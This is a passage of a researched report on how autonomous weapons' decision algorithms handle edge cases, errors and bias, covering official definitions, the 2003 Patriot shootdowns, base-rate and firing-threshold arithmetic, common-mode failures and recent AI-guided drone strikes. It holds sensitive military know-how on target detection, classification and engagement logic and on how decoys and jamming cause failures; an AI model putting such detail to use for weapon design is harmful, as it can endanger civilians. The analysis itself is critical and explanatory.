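# Robustness of decision algorithms in autonomous weapons: edge cases, errors and bias

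## How an autonomous weapon decides, and what robustness means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. Its decision algorithm is the software that turns sensor data into a choice to attack, hold fire, keep searching or abort. Navies have relied on such weapons since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In their war, Russia and Ukraine now both build cheap drones that leave more and more of an attack to software.

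Robustness means keeping performance acceptable when conditions differ from the ones engineers designed, trained or tested the software for. Examples include rain on a camera lens, a faulty sensor, an enemy decoy or a street full of vehicles that the tests didn't include. With most software, a person can notice a bad output and undo it, but an autonomous weapon may act on one within seconds, so its algorithm has to handle these conditions without human correction.

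### Two official definitions

The US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator". Omitting "human" changes little, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

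A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous therefore depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated its software is. A missile that steers itself for the last kilometre is still semi-autonomous if a soldier selected the tank it is aimed at.

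The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) is drafting elements of a possible international instrument. In its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, delegates provisionally agreed to characterise such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a human sets the parameters of the target, or if its users employ it in a way that kills nobody. The delegates may still change the wording or exclude certain types of system.

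The UN experts include identification among the tasks that the machine performs alone, while the Pentagon omits it and specifies what an operator must have selected beforehand. The definition is in dispute in 2026 because the Pentagon is pushing to put AI into its weapons and new drones fall close to the American dividing line. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

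### Three weapons

Close-in defence guns on warships are the clearest case of long-standing autonomy in weapons. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, which combines its own radars with a rapid-fire gun. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it can find an incoming missile and shoot at it without anyone pressing a trigger, because the crew may have only seconds to react.

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy looks for radio transmissions from air-defence radars and dives on the source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of radar but not the individual radar, which makes it autonomous by the American definition.

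Ukrainian pilots fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones by live video, but Russian jamming tends to cut the radio link as the drone nears its target. DroneXL (2026), a trade outlet, describes the usual remedy, camera guidance, in an article on the Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone with a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The operator designates a target from up to 1,000 metres away, the software locks on, and the drone finishes the attack even if the link is lost. This drone is semi-autonomous because a person finds the target and decides to strike. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates the large-scale spread of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

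By late 2026, the software on some drones was choosing the exact target. On 6 July a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer's (2026) New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

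The evidence for this is good but incomplete. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation, the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Ukrainian experts read the code on an onboard minicomputer and said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and the manufacturer, Nvidia, confirmed the model. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the officials who supplied most of the analysis belong to one side of the war. Russia almost certainly flies drones of this kind, but the claim that the one that killed the three people chose its own target depends more on those officials' word.

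The strike also shows why the definitions are hard to apply. One could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous because an operator selected the gas station and the software only chose where to hit it. One could also argue that "propane tanks near this point" is a class of object, and that the software selected the target. The UN wording supports the second reading, because a system can still count as autonomous when a human sets the target's parameters.

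The evidence for other cases varies in strength. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a one-off test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. But "autonomous guidance" can mean only navigation. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, the Molfar Intelligence Institute's study of Russian long-range weapons, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to terrain in the 1980s.

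Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea. Meduza notes that until the Zaporizhzhia strike, armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned in October that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

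### From sensor to release

All three weapons follow roughly the same steps, but they divide those steps differently between rules written by people and models trained on examples.

The chain begins with sensing. The ship's gun sends out radar pulses and measures the echoes, the loitering munition detects signals from other people's radars, and the drone's camera produces a stream of images. Most of the software at this stage is hand-written signal processing, such as filters that remove echoes from waves.

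Detection means separating an object from the background. For radar, a hand-written rule is usually enough. It counts an echo as an object if the echo stands out from the noise and lasts long enough. Camera images are harder because nobody can write down what a truck looks like from every angle, in every light, or when partly hidden by a tree, so detection uses a learned model instead.

Often the same model also classifies the object, which means assigning it to a type. Kramer gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as categories that such a system can learn from thousands of images. The gun's software hardly classifies objects. It checks whether an object is approaching, how fast, and whether it could hit the ship, using limits that engineers set. The munition's software traditionally compares the signal with a library of known radars. On the Kolibri, the operator classifies the object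 by eye. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes another drone, the Bumblebee, whose AI helps to identify a specific target from a database, locks on and guides the drone to the strike, with or without a pilot.

The software then has to follow the object as it moves. The gun's software uses hand-written mathematics to estimate the missile's position and velocity and predict where it will be, then aims there and corrects. A simple camera tracker stores a patch of pixels and searches the next image for the closest match, which goes wrong when a shadow falls across the target. Learned trackers lose the target less often. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with modules that could track targets through shadow and tree cover. Early data from one brigade is weak evidence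 for the size of the gain, and the hit rate measures how often the drone reached the target the pilot chose, not whether the pilot chose well.

The software then applies the engagement rules. It checks whether the object is inside the permitted area, whether its type is on the list, whether the time window is still open, and whether anyone has sent an order to stop. Programmers normally write these checks by hand, because commanders need to know what they are and to change them between missions. Harder legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, cannot be reduced to such checks, and people have to make them before launch.

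The last step is the decision to release or abort, which again usually follows hand-written rules. The gun fires until the threat is gone. A radar-seeking munition dives, though some models can break off and resume circling if the radar stops transmitting. A one-way drone has no separate shot to withhold, so any decision to abort must come while it can still turn away.

Each step relies on the previous step's result without checking it. A rule that permits attacks only on military trucks does not protect an ambulance that the classifier has labelled a military truck. Other steps can fail too. The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on its way to the gas station, and a better classifier alone would probably not have saved the people it killed.

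### What a learned model learns

A learned model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers show it training data, typically images with the right answer attached, and an automatic procedure nudges the numbers until the model's outputs match the answers. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it can't simply be read off from millions of numbers. Engineers then measure performance on test data, images they held back from training. A good test result shows that the model handles images like those in the test. A drone expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained in virtual reality, so a real city already differed from its training data.

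Kramer writes that learning lets a system handle unanticipated situations, but also means no one can fully predict what it might do. The first claim needs qualifying, because an ordinary recognition model returns an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that answer may be nonsense.

The model gives each answer a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers have to check separately how closely these scores match the model's actual accuracy, because a score of 0.93 for "military truck" may not mean a 93% chance of being right. They also set a threshold score below which the weapon does not treat an object as a target.

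The model can wrongly flag something that is not a lawful target (a false positive) or fail to flag a lawful target (a false negative). Suppose a test contains 1,000 images, 100 of which show lawful targets, and the model flags 110 images, 90 of them correctly. It has made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its accuracy, the share of all images it got right, is 97%. A model that never flagged anything would still score 90%. Raising the threshold would typically remove some of the false positives but add false negatives, and the best threshold depends on the mission.

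A camera image alone cannot establish whether a target is lawful. Ukrainian air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. When such a drone correctly recognises a propane tank, its developers can record a success, but if the tank is a civilian object, the attack is a false positive in legal terms. In that case the fault lies with the people who chose propane tanks as a target category, and better recognition makes the result worse.

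### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness is easily confused with accuracy, reliability and predictability. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a given set of cases. Reliability is the probability that a system performs as intended over a stated period under stated conditions, whereas robustness concerns how it performs when those conditions change. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what the system will do in a given situation.

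A radar-seeking munition that attacks any transmitter whose signal matches its library would attack an airport's civilian radar if that signal matched too. Engineers who knew about the airport could predict this attack, so the weapon is predictable even though it hits the wrong target. It may also be reliable, with a motor and seeker that work on 99 flights out of 100, and it may have scored perfectly for accuracy in tests that contained only military radars. But it is not robust, because one condition missing from those tests is enough to make it attack a civilian site.

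A learned tracker can be more robust than pixel matching because it can follow a target in far more conditions, but its engineers have a harder time predicting which images will make it fail.

Security is protection against people who try to read, alter or take over a system. The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so investigators could view its terrain images and code. This poor security made no difference to how the drone flew. Security and robustness overlap when an enemy tries to cause mistakes. A decoy requires no access to the software, only knowledge of what the software responds to. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure, alongside coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. A weapon that copes with bad weather but not with an enemy who uses jamming or deception would therefore be only partly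 robust.

What counts as "acceptable" performance depends on what one measures. The Kyiv Independent described a field test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a practice target, a civilian car, and sent the pictures to a cheap strike drone that was to find the car with its own camera. Light rain blurred the lens and sent the strike drone off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself without the operators' help. The drone coped with the rain if the measure is recovering unaided, but not if it is staying where its operators expect it to be. Over a populated area, those 20 minutes off course could matter a great deal.

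A designer also cannot make a weapon robust simply by having it hold fire whenever anything looks odd. In its definition of failure, the Pentagon says developers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", which rules out a weapon that avoids hitting the wrong thing by never attacking.

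## Errors: false targets, missed targets and repeated mistakes

Any weapon that can choose whether to fire will sometimes attack the wrong thing and sometimes fail to attack a real target. The remedy depends on the source of the error, which may be a dirty lens, an out-of-date map, a poor classifier or a badly written rule.

### Where errors start

Some errors come from the sensor data. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missile launches after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the duty officer thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites may have been working perfectly, but sunlight at that angle produced the same signal as a launch.

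Misclassification occurs when the sensor data are sound but the software assigns the object to the wrong type. Scharre cites an experiment using pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Image-recognition networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

Software can also work as designed but use wrong or outdated information. A weapon that carries the coordinates of a barracks will fly there even if the building became a school years ago.

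Errors in the code can be faulty rules, which the program follows exactly as its designers specified, or software defects, which make it depart from what they intended. Ding (2024) cites a US General Accounting Office report on a defect that let an Iraqi Scud missile through at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The computer of a Patriot air-defence battery counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer used a slightly shortened value, and the resulting error grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours, the error came to a third of a second, enough to make the radar search the wrong part of the sky. The battery never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

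Such defects are hard to eliminate. Scharre reports that the software industry typically has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 at best after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the best rate it would have at least 2,000 errors, though most of them might never matter.

Errors can also arise between components that each work as designed. In his 1984 normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and with so little slack that one failure quickly sets off the next. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, advise engineers to study the properties of such a system instead of looking for a single root cause. A Patriot shootdown in Iraq supports this advice, because it involved several of these errors at once.

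### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. According to the trade outlet FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

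The Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. That made the criteria very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

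The battery received no reply because of two more failures. The Tornado's identification equipment did not answer the encrypted signal because of a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have requested an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its normal links, not that its software fired by itself. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator accepted the computer's classification. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

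The two governments explained the loss differently. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement had contributed too. The British account explains more, because the encrypted identification system had already performed very poorly in many exercises, as noted by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Anyone who treated a missing reply as a sign of hostility could therefore expect some friendly aircraft not to answer.

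On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The accounts agree that the system reported a ballistic missile, but not on why. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command did not explain why they misidentified it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but gives no details.

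John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the service's review of the incidents, gives another version in *Patriot Wars* (2017), in which electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before any shot. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", either not knowing or not remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire at once. The missile flew towards the nonexistent target, and its seeker found the jet instead.

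Central Command described the error as a misclassification that spread from one post to the next. According to Hawley, it began with interference and became lethal because a new safety measure interacted badly with the firing mode. The origin of the error is still unsettled. Hawley knew the system and the Army's inquiry well but was writing 14 years later, and the Defense Science Board warned that investigators often had too little data to determine exact causes.

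In response to the shootdowns, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The recommendations the ministry published include having British liaison officers follow up on what the US did, but not narrower missile criteria, which were for the US to change.

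Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems had since been corrected. Hawley, however, said that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500 flights. But they engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because the base rate, the share of objects in the scene that are targets, was very low. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

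The same thing happens on the ground. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. A sensitive detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A strict detector finds only 80% but wrongly flags just 0.2%. On average, they would produce these results:

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found, out of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
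| Military vehicles missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 990 | 19.8 | about 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 80% |

The sensitive detector sounds excellent, yet two out of three of its flags are wrong, because 2% of a very large group is more than 95% of a very small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real targets that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

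share of flags that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Even if the sensitive detector found every military vehicle, its figure would rise only from 32% to 34%. When targets are rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer civilians.

If half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A manufacturer could truthfully report that figure from a test range, but it would not show how reliable the flags would be on a city street. The base rate can also change within hours. A road that carries army trucks at night may carry commuters in the morning, and a far larger share of the detector's flags will then be wrong, even though the software is the same.

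### Setting the firing threshold

How sure should the software be before the weapon attacks? Let *p* be the probability that an object is a lawful target, C_FP the cost of a wrongful attack and C_FN the cost of missing a lawful target. Attacking has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the attack is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*. Holding fire has an average cost of *p* × C_FN. Attacking is the better choice only if

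(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN, which is the same as *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the probability threshold for firing is 99/100, or 0.99. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Conversely, a threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrongful attack is only four times as bad as a missed target, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

With 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, a flag from either detector in the example would be far too weak to justify an attack by itself. For 99% of its flags to be correct while it still finds 80% of the military vehicles, the strict detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 12,000, instead of one in 500.

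The formula needs a true probability, but a model's confidence score may be much higher than that. The formula also allows only two choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have waited a little longer for better information, although waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

People have to judge how bad a missed target is compared with a false one, because the formula can't. Engineers influence that judgment when they tune a model and choose its default threshold, commanders when they write the rules of engagement, and officials when they approve the weapon. Often nobody writes this judgment down as a ratio, so it can pass unnoticed from one weapon to another. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the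 edge of space. Missing a nuclear warhead would have been a catastrophe, so a low threshold made sense under the formula. The Patriot used logic from that system in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

People disagree about which error is worse partly because the errors harm different people. A missed missile can kill the soldiers it is aimed at, as at Dhahran, while a false alarm can kill a pilot flying home. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board called the missile defence a substantial success, whereas Army investigators called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable. Civilians are further removed from the decision, since the side that sets the threshold for firing may never have to answer to those who die because of it.

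One can also object to assigning any value to civilian lives in a formula. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, prohibits attacks on civilians and requires armies to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, but it doesn't specify a probability. A defender of the formula can answer that every threshold implies some ratio, so refusing to state one only hides it. That seems right, but people can also mistake a stated ratio for a measurement when it is a guess.

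### The same mistake a hundred times

If 100 weapons each make one decision with a 1% chance of error, they will make one error on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%, and the chance that all 100 weapons err is practically zero. But if all 100 run identical software and face the same scene, they will all make the same decision, so there is a 1% chance that all of them err and a 99% chance that none does. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common-mode error. Real fleets fall between these two cases, because identical weapons usually face different scenes.

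Scharre gives the example of the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, when eight aircraft crossed the international date line and the computers on all eight shut down. Each aircraft had the same fault, so flying in a group gave them no protection.

His argument about operational risk starts from what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. He compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that asked permission for each shot would give its operator a chance to halt the attacks after one mistake. If it did not have to ask, it could go on attacking wrong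 targets until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre then multiplies this by the size of the fleet. He argues that even if autonomous weapons failed less often than weapons under human control, a fleet of them could cause a kind of disaster that soldiers would not, because thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

One reply is that engineers can fix a fault in shared software once and copy the fix to every weapon, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. Scharre accepts part of this, since he notes that operators can correct even a fully autonomous weapon before its next mission.

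But the reply works only if someone notices the error, finds its cause and delivers a fix before the next attack. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991, the day after the Scud hit. US forces had ten days between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F/A-18, and on Hawley's account the precaution they introduced in that time contributed to the second loss. If an army launches 100 one-way drones together, there may be no time to correct an error. Shared software makes errors easier to correct over a weapon's lifetime, but it doesn't prevent the losses that occur before a fix arrives.

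Scharre may also overrate the independence of human judgement. If two observers each err independently in 1% of cases, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But the Patriot crews used the same type of equipment and had learned to trust it, so according to Central Command, their agreement gave them more confidence than it should have.

His claim that accidents are inevitable in such systems can also be challenged. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research on "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents through constant training, redundancy and attention to small failures. An accident may be inevitable in theory but still unlikely within the system's working life. Hawley counts nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks among the successes, but not the Army's Patriot units in either 2003 or 2017.

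### Errors reported in 2025 and 2026

No recent case has had a public inquiry like the British one into the Tornado. The clearest case involving a weapon that reportedly chose its own target is the Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and that people were sheltering below.

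That article and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describe a flight error and do not report a misclassification. The error could have come from the camera, the stored terrain images or the steering.

A far deadlier error in 2026 involved AI-assisted targeting rather than an autonomous weapon. On 28 February, an airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and attributed the strike to the United States, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Провал разведки и технологий* (Focus, Ukraine, 2026) credits Bloomberg with uncovering the causes, and *五角大楼调查人员* (Ifeng, China, 2026) gives details from American coverage of the Pentagon's investigation.

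Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If this account is right, the strike involved outdated data and a failure to share information between systems, and some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job.

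The strike and the deaths are established, but the explanation depends on officials' accounts of an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by late October. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress were asking for the findings in July. Maven's role is also unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. Both could be true. An autonomous weapon that drew its targets from the same database would make the same error, and no person would be there to question it before the attack.

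Evidence about earlier uses of Maven is weaker. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises one of the investigation's cases. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends, and a ground commander called in an attack in which the friends were killed and the labourer lost an arm. The US military rejected the labourer's claim. Even if every detail is correct, the software may only have detected a vehicle that a person then judged hostile. The investigation also reports that civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there, but changes in US policy contributed to the rise, so the figures don't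 show how much of it was due to the software.

Corvinak alleged in December 2025 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone malfunctioned in Libya in March 2020, attacked targets in a populated area and caused civilian casualties. The article gives no source for this. Its account is also confused, because it assigns the drone to the Libyan National Army but names the soldiers of Khalifa Haftar, who commanded that army, as the intended targets.

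## Edge cases and situations nobody anticipated

A detector's error rates hold only for scenes like those in which engineers measured them. In use, an autonomous weapon will also meet edge cases, which are rare situations or combinations of conditions near or beyond the limits of what its designers had in mind. It may even meet an unanticipated situation, one of a kind that neither designers nor testers thought of, so that no requirement or test covers it. (A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do, precise enough for the buyer to check.)

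People often call all of these failures "edge cases", but they differ in what would prevent them. More training data would prevent some, a better requirement would prevent others, and neither would prevent the rest.

### Five kinds of difficult situation

Rare conditions that designers foresaw, such as fog or a dead transponder, are the easiest edge cases to deal with. Engineers can stage or simulate them to get more data, or require the weapon to hold fire when visibility falls below a set distance. When a weapon still fails in these conditions, the cause is usually cost or haste. Transponder failure was a known risk in 2003, yet the Tornado's cockpit most likely gave its crew no sign that theirs had lost power.

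A new combination of familiar conditions is hard to anticipate. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Army was familiar with radar interference, launchers on standby and automatic mode, but together they led to a pilot's death. More data helps only a little, because 20 conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations. A rule about how the parts interact would help more, such as requiring a second confirmation before any launcher goes to "ready" in automatic mode, but someone has to notice the interaction before they can write the rule.

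Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, for instance because the place, season or sensor has changed. Even common conditions can cause it, such as January snow in Norway when the model was trained only on summer images. The natural remedy is data from the new setting. Until engineers have that data, a requirement can restrict the weapon to settings where it has passed its tests.

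An opponent can also deliberately create situations that cause mistakes. How often a situation occurred in the past is then a poor guide to how often it will occur, since a trick that works will soon be common. Data helps against tricks engineers have already seen. Requiring a second type of sensor can make tricks harder to carry out, but the opponent can adapt to that too.

Finally, some situations are of a kind nobody thought of. The F-22s whose computers shut down at the international date line may be an example. Developers can't collect data or write a specific requirement for a situation they haven't thought of, so only general limits, such as a short flight time or a small search area, can reduce the damage.

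Whether a situation is unanticipated depends on what the designers knew, so it usually stops being unanticipated once it has caused a failure. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains why this matters to soldiers. If tests reveal that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people and no test has revealed this, they have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over.

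To help the US military specify more of these situations in advance, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled 565 questions about risk in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, drawing on hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. A buyer can turn each question into a testable requirement. The list makes it less likely that someone forgets a known risk, but it contains only risks that people had already thought of. A requirement can also state a goal that nobody knows how to meet. For example, one group of questions concerns whether a system can identify people and objects that the law protects from attack, which is sometimes impossible from an image.

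### When the image is not enough

Some failures are errors of perception, where the software misses information that is in the image. Others happen because the right decision depends on context that no image contains. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether a careful person could decide from the image alone.

The law of war protects anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, as long as they do nothing hostile. For an autonomous weapon, recognising a soldier who stands in the open with raised hands is a perception problem, and more training images would help. A soldier who has only stopped moving and put down a rifle is harder to judge, and a faked surrender can look exactly like a real one.

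The law also protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight. Someone lying still in a field may be wounded, asleep or taking aim. A bandage or tourniquet would be strong evidence of a wound, and software can recognise these fairly well. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), five vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, identified battlefield medical treatments with 67% to 85% accuracy. They did worse when the treatment was only partly visible. The most accurate model scored only 26% on questions that tested whether it would decline to answer. Because these models were recognising treatment rather than injury, their results don't show that software could identify a wounded soldier who has not yet been treated.

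A sharper image can show whether a civilian is carrying a rake or a rifle, but carrying a rifle does not by itself make someone a lawful target. A farmer, for example, may carry one to guard livestock. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

Software may correctly recognise an ambulance that fighters have seized but be unable to judge whether attacking it is lawful, because it cannot detect who is inside or what they are doing. In law, an ambulance loses its protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, and normally only after a warning. Training the software on more pictures of ambulances would not help it make this judgement. A requirement never to attack a vehicle with medical markings would remove the need for the judgement, but would also spare some fighters who abuse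 those markings.

Captured tanks raise a similar problem. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 doesn't establish which side is using it. Painted markings help, but mud can cover them and the enemy can copy them. The software needs information from outside the image, such as an up-to-date map of where friendly vehicles are.

The missing context can also be an ordinary detail that nobody thought to include. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon that moves from one war to another and destroys a house, killing ten civilians, because similar houses had often hidden snipers in the earlier war. Soldiers who knew the street would have doubted a sniper was there, because glare from a nearby glass building spoils the view at the hours when patrols pass. Engineers could have given the software the positions of the sun and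 the building, but only if someone had realised they mattered.

Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, concludes that some of these problems are not data problems and that only people should make the decision to kill in close ground combat. His own experience complicates this conclusion. In 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He had plenty of context, but it was misleading. The examples support the narrower conclusion that neither a person nor a program can settle such cases from an image alone.

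A program could in principle combine images with maps, radio signals and minutes of video, but it can also misuse context. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a computer-generated image of a tank in heavy simulated rain. The model labelled the tank a boat, citing a curved hull and the surrounding water.

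### Two early examples

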